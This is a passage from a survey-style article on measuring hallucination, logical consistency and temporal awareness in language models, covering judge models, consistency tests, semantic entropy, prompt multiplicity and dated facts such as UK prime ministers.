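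In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, with 9,852 items from existing datasets. They compared OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, which writes text, with five "decision models", which only choose a label and give its probability. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinations a judge catches and the share of clean items it passes. Random guessing would score 50%.

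| Type of error | gpt-6-sol | Best decision model |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 81.6% | 78.9% |
| Fabricated or unverifiable | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| Conflicts with the supplied text | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Contradicts itself | 77.1% | 73.3% |
| Breaks the instructions | 78.9% | 71.1% |

The decision models were far cheaper. For the 1,621 items in the first row, gpt-6-sol cost $3.33 and the best decision model, pplx, cost less than two cents. But even the strongest judge was wrong often enough to distort a benchmark, and two judges with the same balanced accuracy could make opposite mistakes. When checking answers against a supplied text, pplx missed 31.5% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 3.2% of clean answers, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%.

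Suppose 100 out of 1,000 answers contain a hallucination. With these error rates, pplx would flag about 97 answers and gpt-6-sol about 353, so their estimates of the hallucination rate would be 10% and 35%, when the true rate is 10%. The pplx estimate is close only because its errors nearly cancel out. About 29 of its 97 flags would be false alarms, and it would miss about 31 real hallucinations. Hallucination rates from different judges are not comparable unless somebody has measured both kinds of error.

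A judge's confidence might show which verdicts need a second look. Liu, Xue and colleagues found that the decision models were overconfident, though less so than the GPT-6 models, and that their confidence was only moderately good at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Still, passing the best decision model's least certain cases to the next best raised balanced accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 points on three of the five types of error. These gains are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the same items to choose how many cases to pass on and to measure the result.

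The judges' results also depended on the dataset. In HADTest, where GPT-4o had inserted the errors, all six judges were 12 to 18 points better at spotting fabrications than contradictions, but they showed no consistent gap on a dataset of errors that models had made on their own. A judge's accuracy on planted errors is therefore a weak guide to its accuracy on real ones.

### Fact-checking without retrieval

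Searching for evidence is slow, and a bad search can mislead the judge. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can check a claim using only what it learned in training. The paper compares 18 methods on nine datasets, which include rare facts, claims in many languages and claims from long answers.

The simplest methods use the probabilities that a model gives to the words of a claim, on the theory that a false claim will seem less likely. Others use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing the text. These often did better. The researchers' own method, INTRA, had the best average result. It works in three steps:

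1. For each of the model's middle layers, it combines the activations for all the words in the claim into one set of numbers.
2. A simple classifier for each layer, trained on claims already labelled true or false, estimates the probability that the claim is true.
3. A formula fitted on further labelled claims combines the estimates into one score.

This takes little enough compute to run on every claim, and Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that such scores could also serve as rewards in training. But a method of this kind can't detect an error about something the model never learned. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to find and correct hallucinations without looking anything up. It correctly separated hallucinated from clean answers 89% of the time on their test set, HADTest, but it often labelled factual errors as clean, which they attribute mainly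 to gaps in the model's background knowledge. A fact that changed after the model's knowledge cutoff would cause the same problem. A score from the model's activations also gives the reader no source to check.

### Whose sources count as truth

A judge that uses retrieval measures whether claims agree with its sources, so the choice of sources matters. FActScore uses Wikipedia, which is reasonable for well-known people, but Wikipedia had articles on only 56.7% of the subjects in the random sample from *LLMPEDIA*. For subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover, Saeed and Razniewski used 133 websites they had scored for quality, and favoured .gov and .edu addresses. They still found no usable evidence for 28.2% of these subjects. Strict rules about sources keep out unreliable pages but also leave more claims undecided, particularly about people and places that universities and governments rarely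 write about.

HalluHard lets the model choose its own sources, so it doesn't need an approved list, but a model can accurately cite an outdated medical guideline and still pass both checks. Fan and colleagues deliberately treat out-of-date information as a separate problem from hallucination, so a low hallucination rate on their test doesn't mean that the advice is current.

Even with good sources, an answer can score well claim by claim and still be unbalanced, because the score ignores what the writer chose to include. Saeed and Razniewski had models write about the same subjects from a left-leaning, a conservative and a neutral scientific point of view. GPT-5-mini's left-leaning article on the Malay people used 13 words from a list associated with that viewpoint, and its neutral article used 2. Articles on Dutch colonisation differed in whether they wrote of plunder or development. Across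 the comparison, however, the point of view changed precision by at most 3.6 percentage points.

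## Logical consistency within and across answers

When two statements contradict each other, at least one is false, even if no source can settle which. Researchers therefore use logical consistency as a proxy for truth when they have no reference answers. The main weakness is that a model can give the same false answer every time.

### Contradictions inside one answer and between answers

Any careful reader can see a contradiction within one answer, such as a claim that Boris Johnson left office for good in July and a claim that he still held it in September. A contradiction between answers is harder to notice because most people ask a question only once. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. Llama 2 70B answered "true" when asked whether an albatross is an organism, and "true" again when asked whether an albatross is not an organism.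 Macaw, an older question-answering model, answered that a magpie is a bird and that birds have wings, but also that a magpie does not have wings. Someone who asked Macaw only the last question would get a wrong answer without seeing the contradiction.

Such conflicts also occur in professional tasks. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) tests how well models judge how much flaws in a clinical trial may have biased its result. The standard scheme has five domains, each with detailed questions and rules that turn the answers into a verdict. The test compares the verdict a model gives directly with the one the rules derive from its answers. For GPT 5.1, only one of the two verdicts was correct in 1,219 cases.

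The contradiction alone doesn't show which verdict is right. GPT 5.1's direct verdict was right in 974 of those cases, or 80%. But in the scheme's second domain, the derived verdict was right in 196 of 287 conflicts, or 68%, and nine of the ten models tested showed the same reversal.

Two answers conflict only if they concern the same thing. A model that names Boris Johnson as UK prime minister on 1 September 2022 and Liz Truss on 1 October has not contradicted itself, since the dates differ.

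### The standard tests

Let P(A) be the probability that a model assigns to statement A. Each test uses statements with a known logical relation and checks whether their probabilities are consistent with it.

| Test | When it applies | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | A and B mean the same | P(A) = P(B) |
| Negation | Any A | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Implication | A implies B | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
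| Symmetry | Relations that hold both ways, such as "is married to" | P(*x* is married to *y*) = P(*y* is married to *x*) |
| Transitivity | Relations that carry over, such as "is older than" | P(*x* is older than *z*) ≥ P(*x* is older than *y*) + P(*y* is older than *z*) − 1 |
| Conditional | Any A and B | P(A) × P(B, given A) = P(A and B) |

The transitivity condition is less obvious than the others. Suppose a model is 90% sure that Ann is older than Bob and 90% sure that Bob is older than Carl. Each premise has a 10% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 20%. The model must therefore be at least 80% sure that Ann is older than Carl.

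If a model answers only yes or no, the conditions become rules about combinations of answers. For example, the model should say yes to exactly one of A and "not A". Cheng and colleagues describe a common score for implications, the share of applicable rules that a model breaks. A rule "if A, then B" applies only when the model affirms A, so a model that denied everything would break none of these rules. Similarly, a model that gave a probability of 50% for every question would pass the paraphrase and negation tests.

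Researchers can obtain P(A) by asking the model for a number. They can also read the probabilities it assigns to words, but these measure how likely each word is to come next rather than how likely A is to be true. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) looked at how a small model, SmolLM2-135M, continued "A computer is not an". It gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055, because dozens of other continuations were also reasonable. After "A computer is an", it gave "airplane" a probability of 0.00003. Richardson and colleagues rescale these probabilities by the rough number of plausible continuations, which gives 0.58 and 0.001.

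They also correct for chance agreement. Suppose the rescaled probabilities of two paraphrases are 0.9 and 0.8. If we treat the two answers as independent, they agree with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If both probabilities were 0.5, the answers would agree half the time. The score is the share of the possible improvement over that baseline, here (0.74 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.48. This is stricter than the table's paraphrase condition, P(A) = P(B). A model that gives 0.5 to both paraphrases meets that condition but scores zero because it favors neither answer.

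### Why incoherent probabilities cost accuracy

Suppose a model gives the statement "Andy Burnham will still be prime minister at the end of 2027" a probability of 0.9 and, in a separate conversation, gives its negation 0.3. The two add up to 1.2 instead of 1. Subtracting half of the excess from each produces a coherent pair, 0.8 and 0.2. The table compares the squared errors for both pairs, using a target of 1 for the statement that proves true and 0 for the other.

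| Forecasts for A and not A | Error if A is true | Error if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 | 0.81 + 0.49 = 1.30 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 |

The coherent pair does better by 0.02 whatever happens to Burnham, so the model could have avoided that part of its error without knowing more about British politics. The same is true of any incoherent pair. On a graph of P(A) against P(not A), the coherent pairs form a straight line that includes both possible outcomes. By Pythagoras' theorem, moving from a point off the line to the nearest point on it brings the forecast closer to both outcomes. For the negation test, this always reduces the error by half the square of the excess.

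This reduction in error is small compared with the error from being wrong. A model that assigned a probability of 0.2 to A and 0.8 to "not A" would be coherent, but its error would be 1.28 if Burnham stayed.

Betting gives another way to see the cost. At the model's prices, a trader could sell it a ticket that pays £1 if A is true for 90p, and one that pays £1 if A is false for 30p. The trader collects £1.20 and pays out exactly £1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, base their main measure on the profit that a trader could guarantee. They use a market with logarithmic prices, and for a negation test with forecasts *p* for A and *q* for "not A" the profit is

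*V* = −2 ln( √(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*) )

The pair 0.9 and 0.3 gives a *V* of 0.067. Because forecasts vary a little between runs, Paleka and colleagues count a test as failed only when *V* reaches 0.01, roughly the value for 0.5 and 0.6. The same error gives a higher *V* near certainty. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 misses a total of 1 by 0.1, as does the pair 0.5 and 0.6, but its *V* is 0.057. This is reasonable because 0.89 implies a probability of 11% for the opposite outcome, eleven times the 1% forecast.

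### How consistent models have been

In ParaRel, an early paraphrase test from 2021, Elazar and colleagues gave models several wordings of the same fill-in-the-blank fact and checked whether the completions matched. Models of the time often changed their answer when the wording changed.

In 2023 Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". A model could learn from one sentence who composed a piece of music, then fail to name the piece when given the composer. This differs from a contradiction because a model that can't answer the reversed question hasn't given a conflicting answer. Newer models did well on WikiProfile's reversed questions when given options to choose from, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in recall.

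Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, built tests from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between people, places and things. The model judges whether a statement is true, then judges its negation and compound statements that join facts with "and" or "or". It is consistent if its verdict on the compound follows from its verdicts on the parts. Before any special training, the models' average consistency was 0.74, compared with 0.5 for random guessing, and they were less consistent on compound statements than on simple ones.

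These tests are useful for forecasts because nobody can check the answers yet. Paleka and colleagues ran ten kinds of test on eight language models, using questions from prediction websites and questions generated from news articles. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the better reasoning models, failed the negation test on 58% of the website questions and 52% of the news questions. It failed the paraphrase test about as often. It failed the implication test less often, on 27% and 18%, but that test is easier to pass because it only requires one number to be no larger than another.

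*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) introduces CRTBench, a newer test of plain reasoning. It has 350 families of five questions, with the answers "Yes", "No" and "Cannot be determined". In one family, the first question states that rain makes the ground wet and that it is raining, then asks about the state of the ground. Another version replaces the rule with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." Others add a double negation, reverse the question or switch to the passive voice. A family counts as consistent only if the model answers all five questions correctly.

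| Model | Accuracy on the original question | Consistent families | Correct on both original and contrapositive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% |

Much of the large gap for GPT-5.4-mini arises because each family gives the model five chances to fail. If errors fell at random, a model that answered 90% of all the questions correctly would be consistent on about 59% of families. But the errors weren't random. GPT-5.4-mini answered both the original and the passive version correctly in 98.7% of families, so its errors came mostly from the logical changes rather than the change of wording. The contrapositive versions also require a harder inference than the originals, so some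 of these failures may be ordinary reasoning errors.

With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4's total did not change, but its consistency on stacked negations rose from 50% to 94% and its consistency on statements with "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%. It answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions in the second group, and was wrong each time. A model that gave this answer to all five versions in a family would not contradict itself, but Gu and Chen's measure would still count the family as inconsistent, so the measure does not distinguish contradiction from excessive caution.

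Gu and Chen ran these tests in April 2026, and current flagship models may do better. But greater size alone may not make models consistent. Richardson and colleagues found that pretrained models did poorly on tests of negation, paraphrase and incompatible statements, and larger models satisfied some of the constraints less often than smaller ones.

### What consistency says about truth

Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts once the outcomes were known. Inconsistency on the trading measure over all ten tests had a correlation with Brier score of 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. Errors on MMLU, a general exam for language models, had weaker correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency therefore seems to help predict forecasting accuracy beyond what general ability predicts,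 although the sample of forecasters was small.

The correlations varied widely between tests. The conditional test had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. The negation test had 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where the forecasters that contradicted themselves more were, if anything, more accurate. A model can pass a negation test by detecting the word "not", whereas giving consistent conditional probabilities probably requires a better understanding of how events depend on each other.

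If inconsistency caused the forecasting errors, removing it should improve the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini. Their program generates related questions, collects the model's forecasts and replaces them with the nearest coherent set, as judged by the trading measure. This made the forecasts more consistent on the tests used for the correction, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other tests.

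This is consistent with the arithmetic for Burnham, because the guaranteed reduction in squared error applies to the two forecasts combined, while the program returns only the forecast for the original question. If A is true, changing that forecast from 0.9 to 0.8 raises its squared error from 0.01 to 0.04. The correction helps only when the model's forecast for the negation contains information that its first forecast lacked.

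Misconceptions weaken the link further. Paleka and colleagues cite an earlier study by Raj and colleagues that found little or no correlation between paraphrase consistency and accuracy on TruthfulQA. This is to be expected of a test built around popular myths, since a model that has learned a myth can repeat it however the question is worded.

A logically valid argument from true premises can still mislead. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* argues that fact-checking systems based on formal logic miss such cases, because people draw conclusions that don't logically follow. For example, "Boris Johnson or Michael Gove was prime minister on 1 September 2022" follows from the fact that Johnson was, but a reader will take it to mean that nobody is sure which of them it was.

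### Detecting false answers by asking again

Adam Kalai asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday three times and got three different dates, which showed that it was guessing. Sampling-based detection automates this kind of check. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that models tend to produce plausible falsehoods when they are uncertain, so a measure of uncertainty can flag answers that need checking. A developer sets an uncertainty threshold, and the system flags any answer above it.

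SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, is designed for longer answers. It has the model answer the same request several times, then checks each sentence of the first answer against the other answers. A sentence that the others don't support is probably invented.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, produces a single number for a question. The system samples several answers and groups those that mean the same, so "Boris Johnson" and "It was Johnson" count as one answer. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, the entropy is

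*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Kalai's three dates form three groups, each with a third of the answers, so the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If ten answers all name Boris Johnson, the entropy is zero.

Varied answers can also cause false alarms. Kang and colleagues distinguish between uncertainty caused by missing knowledge and uncertainty in the question itself. Asked where Barack and Michelle Obama met, a model might say "Chicago" half the time and "at a law firm" the other half. The entropy would be one bit, even though both answers are right.

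The more serious problem is a false answer that the model gives consistently. A model with a June 2026 cutoff, asked in December who the prime minister is, may give the outdated answer "Keir Starmer" ten times out of ten. The entropy of those answers is zero, as it would be for a correct answer repeated ten times. More samples won't reveal the error, because it comes from what the model learned.

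### Changing the prompt

Whereas sampling repeats the same prompt, *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) keeps the question but changes the material around it, for example by shuffling the answer options. The paper uses the term "prompt multiplicity" for cases in which a model's answers to individual questions change while its overall accuracy stays nearly the same. Its measure, ambiguity, is the share of questions whose answers differ between at least two prompts. The table gives results on TruthfulQA and on Med-HALT, a set of medical multiple-choice questions.

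| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Med-HALT | 34.8% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Med-HALT | 34.6% | 31.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | TruthfulQA | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | TruthfulQA | 39.3% | 17.1% |

The two models have almost the same accuracy on Med-HALT, but Llama 2 changed its answer on about twice as many questions. On one of the questions, about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, the base version of Llama 3 8B chose different drugs depending on the order of the options. The Instruct version always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary benchmark would record the same error for both versions. Yet a doctor who asked twice might notice the problem with the base version but would be reassured by the Instruct version's repeated answer.

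Ganesh and colleagues therefore sort answers into stable and correct, stable and wrong, and random. An answer counts as stable if two randomly chosen prompts produce the same answer at least 80% of the time, which allows about one prompt in ten to produce a different one. Correct answers that change with the prompt count as random, since they depend partly on luck. By this standard, the models gave stable, correct answers to only 15–20% of the questions, although their accuracies were 25–30%.

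Most errors on TruthfulQA were stable, while those on Med-HALT were largely random. The difference may come partly from the method. On Med-HALT, Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the answer options. On TruthfulQA, they shuffled only the worked examples before the question, which may be a gentler change. The comparison between two models on the same benchmark avoids this problem.

They also tested whether detection scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones, or stable answers from unstable ones. They compared average scores across 16 open-weight models for four detection methods, including a version of SelfCheckGPT, on three benchmarks. The scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of method and benchmark, but between correct and incorrect answers in only six. On TruthfulQA, none of the four methods separated correct from incorrect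 answers.

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that these methods detect consistency rather than correctness. That is too strong as a general statement, because six of the 12 results were significant and comparing averages can miss useful signals in individual answers. The TruthfulQA result supports the conclusion for misconceptions, which are the errors a reader is most likely to believe already.

### Checking the facts nearby

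Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found that misleading context can change a model's answer even when it had previously answered correctly every time. They identified 995 questions that Qwen3 answered correctly in all 30 attempts. For example, it named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. When the researchers added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on Jacob Palis instead, accuracy on these questions fell from 100% to 33.8%.

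Their explanation is that a model holds a fact more firmly if it also knows the facts around it. They collected about eight related questions for each of 2,000 facts and defined a neighbourhood score:

*S* = *p*₀ × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₘ*)^(1/*m*)

Here *p*₀ is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and *p*₁ to *pₘ* are how often it answers each of the *m* related questions correctly. If it always gets the main question right but gets three related ones right 90%, 90% and 40% of the time, the score is 0.69. The score is zero if there is any related question the model never gets right.

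Xu and colleagues then tested four models under pressure, using only facts that the models had answered correctly every time. When other agents argued for a wrong answer, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell by 16% on the facts with the highest neighbourhood scores and by 26% on those with the lowest. The other three models had similar gaps. Asking a model to reconsider its answer usually helped, but asking it to reason step by step sometimes made it more likely to accept the wrong answer. The gap was not clearly smaller in larger versions of Qwen2.5.

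Despite its name, neighbourhood consistency requires an answer key, because it counts correct answers to the related questions. It can show which correct answers are fragile, but it can't detect a false answer that a model gives consistently if nobody knows the correct one.

### Training for consistency

One approach turns a logical rule into a training loss, a number that training tries to reduce. The *semantic loss* treats the model's probabilities as those of independent events, computes the probability that the rule holds, and takes the negative logarithm. For the rule that exactly one of A and "not A" is true, with probabilities *p* and *q*, the loss is

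−ln( *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* )

| P(A) and P(not A) | Probability that the rule holds | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The table shows two drawbacks of the loss. An unsure model that gives 0.5 to both statements has a higher loss than one that gives the incoherent 0.9 and 0.3, so the loss encourages confidence as well as coherence and could damage calibration. The loss is also the same for a confident falsehood as for a confident truth.

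Training on facts at the same time helps determine which belief the model changes to satisfy a rule. If a model is certain that a magpie is a bird, the loss for the rule "if a magpie is a bird, it has wings" is −ln P(a magpie has wings). The model then learns that magpies have wings even if no training example mentions it. This works only if training keeps the first belief fixed, since doubting that a magpie is a bird would also lower the loss. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) combines the loss with an incomplete set of facts and reports that the model could form beliefs about new facts consistent with what it had already learned.

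Other methods repair a model's answers without changing the model itself. Cheng and colleagues describe BeliefBank (2021) and ConCoRD (2022), which collect a model's answers, add the logical rules that connect them, and use a solver to find the set of answers that best fits both the original answers and the rules. If Macaw assigned high confidence to its answer about birds but low confidence to its answer about magpies' wings, the solver would change the answer about wings. If the high-confidence answer were wrong, the solver could change a right one to match. Checking every combination also takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible transitivity tests grows with the cube of the number of statements. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) checks only negation. It questions the model about a hypothesis and its opposite, then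 reconciles the two answers. This improved both tested models' results on a set of logic problems and reduced the number of questions needlessly marked "unknown".

Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts from knowledge graphs, with the relevant part of the graph in the prompt. Average consistency rose from 0.74 to 0.88, but performance on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell somewhat. They also report a case in which a model was consistent but wrong, so the gain in consistency does not imply an equal gain in truthfulness.

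Xu and colleagues trained a model to keep its answer when the surrounding text changes. They first taught Qwen2.5 100 facts that it had got wrong, using rephrased questions and answers. They then used a frozen copy of the updated model as a teacher. The model saw each question with related or irrelevant text added, and training pushed its answers towards those the teacher gave without the text.

| Measure | Rephrased questions only | Questions with supporting evidence | Training against the teacher |
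|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the new facts | 92.4% | 85.4% | 93.0% |
| Average accuracy under pressure | 30.9% | 33.4% | 60.6% |
| MMLU | 82.9% | 81.1% | 80.1% |

Accuracy under pressure rose by 27 percentage points over the better alternative, while MMLU scores fell by one to three points. The trial was small, with one hundred facts and a single model, but the effect was large. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the same training could also make a model hold on to a falsehood when shown contrary evidence. For example, a model that had learned "Keir Starmer is prime minister" this way might keep saying so even when given Burnham's speeches.

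## Temporal awareness

To judge a sentence such as "Keir Starmer is prime minister", a grader needs to know which period it refers to. Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, therefore write facts of this kind with four parts: a subject, a relation, an object and a time. For example:

(Liz Truss, prime minister of, the United Kingdom, 6 September to 25 October 2022)

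The fact holds on day *t* if *a* ≤ *t* < *b*, where *a* is the start of the interval and *b* is the end. The interval includes its first day but not its last, so only Liz Truss counts as prime minister on 6 September 2022, when she replaced Boris Johnson.

Many facts hold over intervals that have not yet ended. A model with knowledge cutoff *c* can learn that such a fact became true on day *a* and was still true on day *c*. Its answer for any later day is a prediction that nothing has changed.

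Temporal awareness therefore involves three abilities:

- placing a fact in time, which means linking it to the right interval;
- knowing the cutoff *c*;
- knowing today's date, and warning the user when a fact may have ended since the cutoff.

A model can have any of these abilities without the others. For example, it might give every prime minister's dates correctly but still answer as if today were the last day of its training data.

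### Three questions about prime ministers

Between 2016 and 2024 the UK had six prime ministers.

| Prime minister | In office |
|---|---|
| David Cameron | until 13 July 2016 |
| Theresa May | 13 July 2016 to 24 July 2019 |
| Boris Johnson | 24 July 2019 to 6 September 2022 |
| Liz Truss | 6 September to 25 October 2022 |
| Rishi Sunak | 25 October 2022 to 5 July 2024 |
| Keir Starmer | from 5 July 2024 |

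The question "Who was prime minister on 1 June 2019?" gives an explicit date, so a model only has to find whose term includes that date. The answer is Theresa May, regardless of the model's training cutoff or when the user asks.

The question "Who was prime minister when Elizabeth II died?" implies a date without stating it. To answer, a model has to recall that she died on 8 September 2022 and then identify who held office that day, which was Liz Truss, appointed two days earlier. Knowing only the year isn't enough, because three people held the office in 2022. Precise dates are hard for models. When Wallat and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4, to date historical events, accuracy was 27–75% lower for the exact day than for the year.

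Answering "Who is prime minister now?" requires all three abilities. In December 2026 the answer is Andy Burnham, who isn't in the table. A model with a June 2026 cutoff and no search can only name Starmer and warn that the answer may be out of date.

How strongly a model should warn that its answer may be outdated depends on how often the fact changes. The British prime minister changed five times in the ten years after Theresa May's appointment, or about once every two years. If changes came at random at that rate, the chance that a prime minister had left *g* years after the cutoff would be 1 − e^(−*g*/2), which is 22% after six months and 39% after a year. These figures are rough because elections and party crises don't come at random, but they show why a warning is useful here, though it would be a nuisance after "Paris is the capital of France."

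### Why models lose track of time

A language model can give outdated answers even when its training data includes current ones, because more of the data is old. Suppose the data contained equal amounts of text from every month between July 2016 and June 2026, and every piece named the British prime minister of the day without giving a date. Boris Johnson would account for the most mentions, 31%, while Keir Starmer, in office at the cutoff, would account for 20%. A model that simply imitated this text would therefore name Johnson most often. Dates and other clues in real text make the problem less severe, but it still occurs. *Set the Clock* (Zhao et al., 2024) found that Llama 2 models, whose pretraining data ran to 2022, mostly answered questions with facts from earlier years, such as 2019.

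Training data are also thin for the last months before the cutoff, which is why Anthropic gives some models a separate date for reliable knowledge. A model's effective cutoff, the date to which its knowledge of a topic extends, can therefore be earlier than its stated cutoff. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) estimated effective cutoffs by measuring how well a model predicted versions of the same documents from different months, such as successive edits of a Wikipedia article. The date of the version the model predicts best is an estimate of when its knowledge of that source stops.

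The effective cutoffs often differed from the stated ones and varied between sources within one model. Cheng, Marone and colleagues found two causes in the training data. New collections of web pages contain many old pages, and the programs that remove duplicates often miss near-identical copies, so several old versions of an article can remain alongside the new one. A single published cutoff can't describe this variation, since a model might be current on elections to within a month but a year behind on drug guidelines.

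Post-training usually does little to improve temporal awareness, because its examples mostly pair a question with an answer without giving the date on which the answer was right. The model also cannot work out today's date from its parameters, which do not change during use. Developers of chat products can add the date to the instructions the model receives before each conversation, but a programmer who sends questions directly to the model may leave it out.

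### Whether models use the date in the question

Language models sometimes give the same answer whatever date a question specifies. Mistral-7B correctly named Nawaz Sharif when asked who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992, but it also named him when Wallat and colleagues changed the year to 1995, 2010 and 1970. They suggest that the model favours popular answers.

To see how common this is, they altered questions from several datasets in ways that should have little effect or a predictable one. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that six models lost after these changes.

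| Change to the question | Example | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Relative date | "in 2019" becomes "5 years ago" | 28–50% |
| No date | "in 2019" disappears | 40–49% |
| Reversal | "Who was president in 2012?" becomes "When was Obama president?" | 47–68% |

The drop in performance with relative dates is surprising because Wallat and colleagues controlled for simple explanations. They calculated each relative date from the year the model treated as the current year, and checked that the models could subtract five years from it. The models could do the arithmetic and had already given the right answer, but many still failed when they had to combine these steps.

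GPT-4 correctly answered 43% of the questions when they included a year, and it still answered about half of those correctly when the year was removed. Some questions describe an event so specifically that the year adds nothing, and others have a famous answer that a model will give for any year. A high score on questions that include a year is therefore weak evidence that a model has connected its facts to dates.

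Bajpai, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Temporally Consistent Factuality Probing for Large Language Models*, tested whether models know the order of events. Their task, TeCFaP, has a model complete sentences such as "Meteora was released by Linkin Park immediately after". The right completion is *Hybrid Theory*, the band's previous album. The dataset covers 66 sequences of this kind, from entertainment, politics, technology and business, with eight wordings in each direction of time. It has three metrics:

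- Temporal factuality is the share of the correct answer's words that the model produces in an unbroken run.
- Temporal consistency is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same completion, right or wrong.
- Temporally consistent factuality gives credit for a correct answer only if every wording in that direction gets the same completion.

| Model | Factuality | Consistency | Consistent factuality |
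|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 3.6% | 64.9% | 1.5% |
| Falcon 7B | 3.0% | 41.5% | 1.1% |
| LLaMA 7B | 1.5% | 13.3% | 0% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 1.1% | 13.3% | 0.1% |

GPT-J was by far the most consistent, but nearly all of its answers were wrong. These are small models from 2021 to 2023, and the task is scored harshly. A sensible completion such as "Meteora was released by Linkin Park immediately after a long tour" would score zero. The near-zero joint scores are weak evidence about current models, which follow instructions much better.

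*Temporal Referential Consistency* (Bajpai and Chakraborty, 2025) later tested a stronger model on ordinary questions. Each question comes in two versions with the same answer, one referring to an event and the other to a date. For example, one version asks which employer the historian Jaroslav Pelikan worked for right before Concordia Seminary, and the other replaces "Concordia Seminary" with "January 1949", the month he joined it. The answer to both is Valparaiso University. The English test set of the benchmark, TEMP-ReCon, has 4,426 queries.

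The table gives the share of exact matches. Every prompt contained three worked examples. For the rows marked "with reasoning", the researchers chose examples similar to the question and included the steps that led to the answer.

| Model | Right by event | Right by date | Same answer to both | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 5.0% | 26.8% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with reasoning | 17.8% | 13.5% | 23.3% | 10.4% |
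| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.4% | 25.4% | 33.8% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 40.2% | 36.4% | 42.2% | 29.0% |

Both models did better when the question referred to an event than when it gave a date. This may be because biographies and lists often name a person's previous job or predecessor, whereas the date version requires the model to find the interval containing the date and then the one before it. Without the reasoning examples, Gemini answered only the event version correctly in 17% of the pairs, so it had stored the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the date. In another 15%, it gave the same wrong answer to both versions. Reasoning examples cut the gap between event and date questions from 11 points to 4, much as thinking helped models recall facts on WikiProfile.

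The gap between the two versions is more useful than the absolute scores, which are low partly because exact-match grading marks correct answers wrong if their wording differs slightly. With partial credit for shared words, Gemini scored 47.5% by event and 39.0% by date without the reasoning examples.

### Medical guidelines

In medicine, an old fact can matter as much as a new one. A doctor treating a patient today needs the current guideline, but someone reviewing a decision from 2018 needs the guideline that applied then. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin et al., 2026) gives the example of South Korea's obesity guidelines, which changed as new drugs became available.

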